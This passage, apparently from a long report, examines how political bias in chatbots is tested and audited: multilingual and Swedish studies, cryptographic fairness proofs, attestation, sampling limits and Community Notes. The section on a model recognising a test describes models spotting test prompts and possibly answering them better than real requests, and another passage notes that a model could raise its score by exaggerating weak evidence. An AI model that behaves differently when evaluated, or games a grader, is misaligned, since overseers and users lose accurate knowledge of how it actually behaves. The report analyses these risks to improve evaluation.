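The other five models averaged +0.83. The study then measured the distance between each model's score and each party's position on the same −2 to +2 scale, and averaged the distances over 97 issues. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates.

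This measure tends to put a cautious model near the moderate parties. A model that balanced every text would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. The distance would be 2 for a party that completely agreed or disagreed on every issue, and 1 for a party that mildly agreed or disagreed on every issue. So a model can be "closest" to a party because that party takes milder positions, even if the model favours none of its policies.

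The same writing habits could also put a model on the left in one country and near the middle in another. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 backed single-payer healthcare, which counts as left-wing in the United States but would be much less distinctive in Sweden, where taxes already fund most healthcare. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, an American study with a similar design found that all the models it tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

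The two tests' results for Grok are more similar than the headlines suggest. In both, Grok was further to the right than the other major models, particularly on gender. The Decoder reports that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, matching Musk's. In the Swedish test, it opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. It was an outlier among the models in that test, but its average position was not unusual for Swedish politics.

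A different task can produce a different result, even in a country neighbouring Sweden. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish analysis from early 2026, which concluded that chatbots were biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Asking a model which party to vote for may reveal a preference that asking it for a policy brief does not.

### Wording and language

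The Swedish study's "neutral" prompts show how much a test's results can depend on its wording. One asked for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". The positive and negative versions added that this was a good or a bad idea, but the neutral version already assumed that Sweden should adopt it. Under the neutral wording, none of the six models mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok supported both the third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, with average scores of +0.83 and +0.79, although Swedish conservatives tend to oppose the first and favour the second. The results seem to reflect the prompts' wording more than any political slant in the models.

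The Swedish prompts came from templates such as "Write an essay about X", with a political statement in place of X. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared templates with more natural prompts that another AI had written, using real users' messages as examples. The two kinds of prompt gave systematically different estimates of the same model's views. The difference was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral, because templates then overstated the model's lean toward the inserted statement. This weakens any claim about a model's stance on a proposal. It matters less for the finding that Grok differs from the others, because every model got the same prompts.

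Language can affect political slant more than the choice of model does. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages, using about 74,000 passages written by the models. In each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position on each topic, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers converted the passages to numbers and trained a simple classifier to distinguish those for the position from those against it. They then used the classifier to measure where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Because the scale came from each model's own passages, nobody had to define the political centre.

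The slant of the models' neutral passages varied with the language. Of the systematic variation, 62% involved the language, 26% the topic and 12% the model. No language leaned consistently to one side, since two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or in the opposite order on another. A developer therefore can't correct the problem with a fixed adjustment for Arabic or Thai, and a good score in English is weak evidence about answers in other languages.

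However, systematic variation made up only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences among passages with the same model, language and topic, mostly because their prompts were worded differently. That share stayed the same when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers. A tester who tries one wording therefore learns little about a model's general position. The study's translations also consisted of short fixed phrases, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from those particular phrases.

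Amayuelas and colleagues also used Anthropic's method on pairs of passages for and against each position. Their AI grader judged 14.5% of pairs uneven, and the uneven pairs favoured the pro side 11.5 times as often as the con side. The problem was worst for gender, immigration and climate change in every model. Models also refused to write the con side 2.86 times as often as the pro side. However, refusals were rare, and three of the models accounted for most of this gap.

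"Pro" and "con" don't map neatly onto left and right, so the excess of con-side refusals isn't necessarily a refusal to argue for conservatives. The pro side of "democracy" supported democratic governance, and the pro side of "military" supported defence operations. A model that declines to argue against democracy may be responding to the request rather than to who would benefit. In the Swedish study, where the prompts concerned ordinary policy proposals, models followed instructions to argue for a proposal less often (83% to 93% of the time) than instructions to argue against one (97% to 99%). But refusals don't explain all the unevenness, because four of Amayuelas and colleagues' models almost never refused and were still less even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change than on other topics.

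### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will treat users only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A model that can tell a test from a real request may answer the test in the way graders are likely to reward. Even if nobody intends this, training that rewards balanced answers to test-like questions could teach a model to be balanced mainly when a question looks like a test.

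Templated prompts are easy to recognise. Chalkidis asked three people and three language models to rank real, templated and AI-written prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The people ranked a real prompt first 39% of the time and a templated one 25% of the time. The models ranked a templated prompt first only 16% of the time, and agreed with each other much more than the people did. This shows that models can spot artificial prompts, but it does not show whether they answer them differently.

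If they do, a pass becomes much less informative. In the earlier example, impartial systems passed a test 90% of the time and partial ones 10% of the time, so a pass raised a critic's estimate that a system was impartial from 10% to 50%. Suppose partial systems recognise the test half of the time and then behave like impartial ones. Their chance of passing rises to 50%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

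An impartial system is now less than twice as likely to pass as a partial one, so a pass raises the critic's estimate of the probability that the system is impartial to only about 17%.

Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions for its political slant test so that others could reproduce its results, but any developer can now train a model on them. Keeping the prompts secret would prevent that, but critics would then have to trust the tester. Testers can write fresh prompts each time and make them look like real messages, as Chalkidis recommends. They can also grade real conversations, as OpenAI did, but outsiders can't check the result without access to users' messages.

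### When the evidence favours one side

If equal treatment were the wrong standard, a test would give misleading results even if no model could recognise that it was being tested. One of Anthropic's task types is a request for research that supports a position. Suppose a tester asks a model for research showing that humans are the main cause of recent global warming, and then for research showing that they are not. An honest model could cite a great deal for the first request and very little for the second. A grader that looks for similar strength of evidence would probably mark this pair down. The model could get a better score by exaggerating the weak case or leaving out much of the strong one.

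The Post's test had a similar problem. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy. Answers like this helped Gemini get the best result in the test, presenting both sides 93% of the time. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the Post's topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

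A symmetry score alone can't show whether a model is impartial. Suppose a test has 100 pairs. In 80, the question is about values or the evidence is evenly divided. In 15 the evidence clearly favours the left, and in 5 it clearly favours the right. A model that reports the evidence faithfully treats only the first 80 pairs symmetrically, so it scores 80% and appears to lean left. A model that treats every factual dispute as evenly balanced but gives the right worse arguments on 20 questions about values would also score 80%, although it is both slanted and inaccurate.

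Testers could look for proportion instead of symmetry. Vlahos and colleagues gave their AI judges a definition based on Wikipedia's policy, which requires articles to present significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, without exaggerating fringe views. This standard doesn't require false balance, but someone has to decide the proportions. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, which is a reason for a model to take the arguments for it seriously. That support does not show that the death penalty deters murder, and evidence about deterrence would not show whether it is just. A party that distrusts universities will also reject expert consensus as a way to set the proportions. As with base rates, whether unequal treatment counts as bias depends on a fact that the parties dispute.

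Fisher and colleagues conclude in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can approximate neutrality but not achieve it. As Bruinsma and colleagues summarise the argument, neutrality has several meanings that can conflict, and removing all political judgment from a model is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. The global warming example supports this, because giving both positions equal space would treat a settled question as open, and any other split requires a judgment about which evidence counts. But some approximations are much better than others, and a tester who knows what kind of request a user is making can choose between them.

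Equal help is a reasonable standard when someone asks for advocacy. A student who asks for the best case against a carbon tax knows that the answer will be one-sided, so a model can help both sides of a debate equally without deceiving anyone, as long as it doesn't invent evidence. When the student asks whether carbon taxes reduce emissions, the answer should reflect the evidence even if it favours one side. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its stated aims for Claude, which are to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate about any topic. A single average over all nine types of task doesn't show how well a model meets each of these aims.

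For questions of fact, a tester can use a swap test that changes only which party the evidence helps. The tester might invent a study of 2,000 people, with no comparison group, which found that a job-training programme raised employment by five percentage points. In one version a Democratic governor introduced the programme, and in the other a Republican did. An impartial model would point out the missing comparison group equally often in both. Because the study is invented, the parties don't have to agree about any real evidence first. But a model could pass and yet cite mostly left-leaning research when it answers real questions, because the test doesn't measure which real studies the model can recall or tends to cite.

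## Commitments, cryptographic proofs and outside audits

Someone who tests a chatbot can see how it answered them, but not whether the developer runs the same model for everyone else or will still be running it next week. Critics who suspect the developer have little reason to believe its promises on either point. Cryptographers have long worked on how one party can convince another that a statement is true when neither trusts the other. Their methods let a distrustful party check some claims about an AI system without taking the developer's word.

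### Procedural regularity

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, start from a modest demand. People should be able to know that the operator used the same procedure for them as for everyone else, and did not design it to disadvantage them in particular. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. It requires that:

- the operator applies the same rule in every decision
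- the operator fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect
- anyone who has the rule and a person's data can reproduce the decision
- if the rule involves chance, nobody with a stake in the result controls the random numbers.

An operator might try to show that its system is impartial by publishing the source code, but Kroll and colleagues argue that this is neither sufficient nor necessary. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its code. In machine learning, the code shows only how the system learns, because the rule it applies comes from the data. A rejected loan applicant who has read all the code also can't tell whether the bank used it in her case. If the code uses random numbers, the bank could have rerun the program until it produced the answer the bank wanted.

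An operator can prove facts about a rule without publishing it. Operators sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a tax authority that published the signs of evasion it looks for would teach tax cheats to avoid them.

### One loan decision

A commitment is a short fingerprint that the operator computes from a file and a random key. Nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint, and the operator can't later produce a different file that matches it. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope.

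A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that he thinks are identical. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. Proofs about software also rely on random challenges. The operator expresses the calculation as equations, and the challenges would almost certainly expose a false calculation.

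Maria, the loan applicant with a two-year career gap, earns $38,000 and has missed no payments. Under its secret rule, the bank gives one point for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 10 points for each missed payment and 5 for each year out of work, and approves anyone with at least 30 points. Maria gets 28.

1. In January, before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its rule in a newspaper, which fixes the date.
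2. Maria applies in March. The bank commits to her data and to its decision, and gives her the keys to both so that she can check them.
3. The bank produces a zero-knowledge proof that the January rule, applied to her data, gives a refusal.
4. Maria's computer checks the proof. She doesn't learn the pass mark, or that the rule penalises career gaps.
5. Tom, another applicant, checks his own proof against the same January commitment, so both know that the bank used one rule.

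If Maria sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule, and the bank can't substitute a more respectable one because the fingerprint wouldn't match. The bank might refuse or claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could then assume the rule would have hurt the bank's case, as US courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Maria now knows that the bank did not invent a reason to refuse her after seeing her name. But the rule may be biased, and Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. The bank could have tried 20 rules on past applicants in December and committed to the one that rejected the most women.

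The bank can also prove some facts about the rule's content while keeping the rule hidden. For example, it can use a swap test to prove that Maria's result would have been the same if she were a man. Maria's lawyer could also ask the bank to prove that the rule ignores time out of work. The bank couldn't do this, and its failure would be evidence that the rule counts time out of work. A critic can therefore check a specific suspicion without seeing the rule, if someone can express the suspicion as a calculation.

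Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code. If employers push mothers out of work, a bank can prove that it followed its rule, but that proof doesn't show whether the rule should count the gaps in their employment. Constraints on how the bank decides can't guarantee unbiased decisions, so someone still has to examine the results.

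Rules that involve chance need an extra safeguard. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. Parties who distrust each other can generate a random number together. Each party commits to a number, then all reveal and combine their numbers. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose at random, and committing first stops the last party from changing its number after seeing the others.

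### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Researchers have since built systems that prove a hidden model meets a stated fairness measure. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate containing a number, ε. The certificate guarantees that anyone whose other details are within distance ε of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their sex. If Maria's ε is above zero, changing her sex alone would not change the bank's decision.

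FairProof's distance counts every detail except the protected ones. A man with no career gap may therefore be too far from Maria for her certificate to cover him. Critics who consider the gap irrelevant would leave it out of the distance, which could change the result.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, deal with groups. Their system can prove that the gap between two groups' approval rates is below a public threshold, and it also works with some other group measures. It has three phases:

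1. The company commits to a model and proves that it meets the threshold on data the company has chosen.
2. Each customer gets a decision in about a quarter of a second and sends the auditor a fingerprint of their application and the answer.
3. Later, the company proves that the gap across all the recorded applications is below the threshold. For a random sample, it also proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint.

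The last phase prevents a company from passing with convenient data or using a different model for its customers. If a company falsifies the gap by an amount ε, and the auditor checks ν applications from each group, then:

chance of escaping ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a company that hides one percentage point of the gap has about five chances in a billion of escaping detection, and one that hides a quarter of a point has about one chance in 116.

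The choice of measure matters more than these odds. With a threshold of five percentage points, OATH would reject the first section's lender, which ignored applicants' districts and approved 70% from one and 40% from the other. OATH would certify the same lender after the lender adjusted its cut-offs to equalise the rates, even though that adjustment made it less impartial in Gert's sense. OATH's own method for meeting the threshold gives each group a separate cut-off.

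Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid running the model on individual cases. They calculate an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and a few facts about the population, such as each group's average income and how far incomes stray from it. Those facts could come from a census. For the simplest kind of model, with one input, the limit is:

0.25 × weight × difference between group averages + 0.5 × weight × largest deviation from a group average

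If the weight is 1, the averages differ by 0.2, and the largest deviation is 2, then the limit is 0.05 + 1, or 1.05. Since a gap in approval rates can't exceed 1, this limit doesn't rule out any possible gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are above 1 and treat them as scores for comparing the fairness of models with the same structure and population data. Comparing scores across datasets can mislead. One of their networks for German credit decisions had a gap of 1.4 percentage points and a score of 301, while a network trained on COMPAS data had a gap of 25 percentage points and a lower, and therefore better, score of 173.

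The systems also differ in speed and in the size of model they can handle:

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One applicant | Up to about 130 parameters | About 1 minute on a German loan dataset, about 4 at the largest size |
| OATH | All recorded applications, with 7,600 checked individually | A simple statistical model (logistic regression) | About 83 minutes for the final audit |
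| FairZK | Any population with the stated averages and ranges | 47 million parameters | Just under 6 minutes |

OATH can handle larger models, but slowly. Franzese and colleagues say an efficient existing method would need about nine minutes to prove one decision by a large image-recognition network. At that speed, 7,600 checks would take about 47 days on one machine.

Language models are larger still. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 2,700 answers in Anthropic's paired-prompt test would take four weeks, even if each answer needed only one run. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such proofs still take too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

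Other systems prove facts about training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as a count of the articles from each newspaper.

All these proofs certify a chosen measure on chosen data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model with a valid certificate can still fail on new data of the same kind, so auditors need test data that is independent of the model.

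### Tying the audited model to the one in use

For large models, hardware attestation takes much less computation than a mathematical proof because it relies on a chip instead. The developer runs the model in a protected area of a processor, which is designed so that even the developer's staff can't read or alter its contents. The chip computes a fingerprint of the model and its software and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer, and anyone can check the signature.

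*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes audits that run inside such an area. Outsiders can verify which tests were run on which model, and that nobody changed the results, without trusting the auditor's staff or computers. The audit report includes the model's fingerprint. When a user opens the chatbot, their app can request a fresh attestation from the server and compare its fingerprint with the one in the report. The two won't match if the developer has changed even a single weight.

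Elections show why it is useful to check that the software in use is the version that was audited. Many US jurisdictions require certified voting software, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used updated, uncertified versions under pressure to fix bugs or add features. AI developers also update their products often, and each update would need a new audit unless a rule exempted changes too small to matter.

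The fingerprint can also cover the system prompt. If xAI had used attestation for Grok, users could have checked that the published prompt was the one in use, but that would not have revealed Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. The fingerprint doesn't cover the web pages a model finds when it searches.

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer and design. This is often an improvement, since the manufacturer usually has no stake in the dispute. But the developer or its cloud provider normally keeps the chip in its own building, and researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from protected chips. A critic who thinks the developer would go to great lengths to deceive people may not be satisfied.

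### The assumptions behind the guarantees

| Guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The operator can't change a committed rule | Nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint |
| OATH's records match what customers sent | The function that makes the fingerprints behaves like a random one |
| FairProof's certificates are genuine | Certain problems on elliptic curves are too hard to solve |
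| The attested model is the one that is running | Nobody can forge the chip's signature or extract its key |

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which might seem to threaten these assumptions. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with up to three variables each. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly. Anyone can write the task of breaking a fingerprint as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough method would break commitments.

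The guarantees in the table still hold because none of them depends on the conjecture. They require specific problems to be infeasible at the sizes people use, and a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can still be far too slow to be practical at those sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fine-grained cryptography does build on conjectures of this type, but these systems don't use it.

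Attacks on particular schemes are a more realistic danger. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard, and that the attack still takes exponential time. But the attack roughly halves the number of bits of security, and each lost bit halves an attacker's work. AI could find weaknesses in deployed schemes too, so a certificate should state which scheme it relies on.

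Quantum computers are another risk for proofs based on elliptic curves. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit in which a bank proves that its credit scores come from an approved model. According to the paper, a proof of this kind is acceptable because the audit will matter for only five to ten years, and a quantum computer probably won't break the scheme in that time. A later break would let people forge new proofs, but would not discredit a proof that an auditor had already checked and dated.

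### What a clean sample leaves possible

Auditors often can't check every decision, so they check a random sample. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 real uses of a system at random and finds no biased decision. If p is the true share of biased decisions, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.001:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1 decision in 1,000 is biased. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, that still allows about 1,000 biased ones. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about three million tests without a failure. Only testing every case could show that the rate is zero.

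A low overall rate can also hide a serious wrong to a few people. If a bank mistreats one applicant in 10,000, perhaps those who have sued it before, 3,000 random checks have only a 26% chance of including any of them. Requiring proof that every decision followed the bank's rule would catch mistreatment that broke the rule, but not mistreatment written into it.

The calculation also requires the sample to come from real use. An auditor who writes 3,000 political questions learns how the model answers those questions, but users may ask different ones. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them. Even an auditor who inspects the model itself cannot always rule out deliberately hidden behaviour.

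### Auditors' access and independence

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing the party changes the answer | Why it changes, and whether other users get the same model |
| Weights | Signals inside the model, and its answers to unlimited private tests | Why the developer trained it that way |
| Training records | The data, the instructions to human raters and the reasons for changes | Anything the developer left out of the records |

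Kroll and colleagues regard testing with queries alone as the weakest way to understand a system. They cite a study in which changing a web user's stated gender changed which job advertisements appeared, but the researchers couldn't identify the mechanism. Franzese and colleagues add that a company can dismiss bias found this way as an overlooked bug. Training records could show whether staff had known about the problem and left it alone.

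Anyone, including a newspaper or a political opponent, can send queries to a public chatbot and publish the results. Auditors who want the weights or records normally need the developer's consent or a legal order. If they depend on consent, the developer can choose whom to admit and whether to invite them back. The system's critics may therefore trust these auditors less than those who only send queries, even though these auditors know more about the system.

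An auditor has a reason to please whoever hires it, whether that is the developer or its critics, and a developer that hires the auditor may also be free to keep a bad report private. A regulator can appoint someone independent of the developer, but this won't reassure people who see the government as a party to the dispute, as many would if the dispute were about a chatbot's answers on the president. Developers could instead pay into a common fund for audits, and a jointly generated random number could decide which qualified auditor examines each system.

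OATH's guarantees also depend on the auditor's independence. Franzese and colleagues assume that the company, the auditor and the customers don't collude, and argue that severe legal penalties deter companies and regulators from colluding. This argument is less reassuring when the auditor is a private firm that hopes the company will hire it again.

Cryptographic proofs and attestation let anyone check that an auditor reported the results correctly, so the auditor's honesty matters less in that respect. But somebody still has to choose the measure, the data and the tolerance, so Northpointe and ProPublica could each have obtained a valid proof of its own claim about COMPAS.

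## Approval from opposing sides as a measure of impartiality

A developer could ask both sides to rate an AI system's answers, which would avoid choosing a measure that only one side accepts. If supporters and opponents of legal abortion approve about equally of the same answer about abortion, neither side has much reason to complain. Nobody has to specify in advance what a fair answer would contain.

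### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed in 2025 that when a chatbot answers a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He rejected the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on how people vote might hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop them from changing their minds.

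Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the definition precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They measure how much each side approves of every available answer. They discard an answer if another pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where pleasing one side more means pleasing the other less. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

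Suppose a user asks whether the government should tax carbon, and a tester tries five answers:

| Answer | Approval from supporters of the tax | Approval from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 80% | 40% |
| Argues against the tax | 42% | 78% |
| Gives both cases in detail | 69% | 67% |
| Gives both cases vaguely | 60% | 60% |
| Refuses to answer | 30% | 30% |

The vague answer and the refusal each get equal approval from both sides, but both sides prefer the detailed answer, so those two responses are not on the frontier. Of the three that remain, the detailed answer has the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

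With only a few answers to compare, choosing the one with the smallest gap in approval can work poorly. If the frontier consisted of one answer with approval of 66% and 68% and another with 78% and 67%, this rule would select the first, even though the second has 12 points more approval from one side and only one point less from the other. A tester could instead choose the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side, which would be the second. Stray and colleagues found that the choice between these rules made little difference to their results.

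The standard of approval from both sides has been called political neutrality, but it is closer to impartiality. An answer can take a side and still be chosen if both sides approve of it, and the rule would make the same choice if the two sides swapped labels. Meeting the standard doesn't show that the developer had no favourite, because a slant that nobody notices doesn't reduce approval.

### What Americans approved of

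Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as gun control and immigration. They chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it, and collected eight answers to each question, or 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

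The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Stray and colleagues grouped participants by their position on each issue, whereas surveys of perceived slant usually ask which party an answer favours. Grouping by position matters because opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, hardly split along liberal and conservative lines.

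The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The last column shows the share of issues on which each kind of answer was the maximum equal approval answer.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
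| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Opposing sides approved of Grok's default answers as evenly as they did the balanced ones, but the default answers reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. A tester who looked only at the gap in approval between the sides would have missed that both sides would usually have preferred another available answer.

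On average, each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower than its approval of answers that argued only for its own side. But the gap was 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues think these participants objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" in a complaint about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

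When people rated an answer's fairness, the average loss was at most 2%, so they considered an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one. One person's opinion is therefore poor evidence that an answer is fair, and a tester may detect a slant only by comparing the two sides' ratings.

These results are encouraging, but a score of 0.68 falls short of "agree", and the ratings were blind, whereas real users know whose chatbot they are using. In the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT, facts about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive made ChatGPT less persuasive, and they might lower approval too.

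### How Community Notes finds agreement

The social network X applies a similar principle to fact-checking. In its Community Notes program, volunteers propose short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which a large or well-organised camp could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as follows:

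rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The two factors place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when a rater and a note are at the same end of the scale and negative when they are at opposite ends. The program estimates the scale from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone being labeled liberal or conservative. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint. X shows a note to everyone only if its intercept is at least 0.40 and some further conditions are met.

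Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and there are two camps with factors of +1 and −1. A partisan note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the +1 camp and 0.1 from the −1 camp. A note factor of 0.4 accounts for both averages (0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1), so the note's intercept is 0. If both camps rate a note at 0.9, the ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so the note's factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.4. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes this second result as the general pattern for notes that bridge a divide.

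Extra supporters from one camp don't help the partisan note. If 95 of its 100 raters belong to the +1 camp and each rates it either helpful or not helpful, 86% of its ratings are favourable, enough to pass the old 84% rule. But the same factor still explains the ratings, so the intercept stays at 0. When either the factor or the intercept could explain the ratings, the program tends to attribute them to viewpoint, because it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors.

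This penalty also makes the system slow. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note whose ratings average 0.5, after adjusting for the overall mean and the raters' generosity and viewpoints, therefore needs 36 real ratings to reach an intercept of 0.40. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

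X says its staff cannot edit the notes. It also publishes the program's code and, every day, the notes and ratings that go into it. Outsiders can run the code on the data and check which notes should have appeared. They could check much less with Grok's published system prompts.

### Whether the accusations stopped

Community Notes did better than the 84% rule at pleasing both parties, but did not please them equally. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Democrats found the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten points. In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. One possible reason is that the right-leaning volunteers who rate notes are not typical Republicans.

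Both sides still seem to learn more from notes than from bare warnings. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, with either a note or a plain flag on the misleading ones. They estimated that when a note replaced an expert's flag, misleading posts that suited people's own politics seemed more misleading to them, by 4.5 percentage points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Biden supporters. But *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* found that both Republicans and Democrats considered expert panels more legitimate than basic panels of laypeople, though the margin was smaller among Republicans.

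The program also produced a new disparity for people to argue about. Renault and colleagues found 2.3 flagged Republican posts for every flagged Democratic one. A post on the blog Science 2.0 replied that Democrats "mobilize" to request notes, and that sceptics take the figures to mean only that Republicans are "caught twice as often".

Renault and colleagues tested two explanations of this kind. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample of posts from X. Democratic volunteers may have proposed more notes, but if that had caused the imbalance, requiring agreement across camps should have reduced it. Instead, it grew. Republicans had written the posts behind 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the notes that both camps rated helpful. This is good evidence against the simplest accusation of bias, though it depends on the right-leaning raters judging posts roughly as other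 Republicans would.

The best-known accusation came from X's owner, Elon Musk. He had repeated Donald Trump's February 2025 claim that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of President Volodymyr Zelensky, and Community Notes temporarily corrected some of his posts. Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) quotes him as responding that the program was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media". Columbia Journalism Review noted that he gave no evidence. Making the ratings public did not prevent the accusation, but Musk could have pointed to suspicious ratings, and anyone else could check his claim.

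### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, though humans still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues run the program at Musk's company SpaceXAI. Their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), reports that in June 2026 their AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. Musk's company therefore writes about half of the notes shown on his platform, and the main safeguard against slant is that people from both camps have to approve them.

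Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Their statistical model gives these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

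No group preferred the human notes, so the AI notes were a Pareto improvement. But the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters grew from about 3 points to 11, because the left liked the AI notes much more than the human notes and the right liked them only slightly more. A critic on the right could call this a new bias, although the right would be no happier with the human notes.

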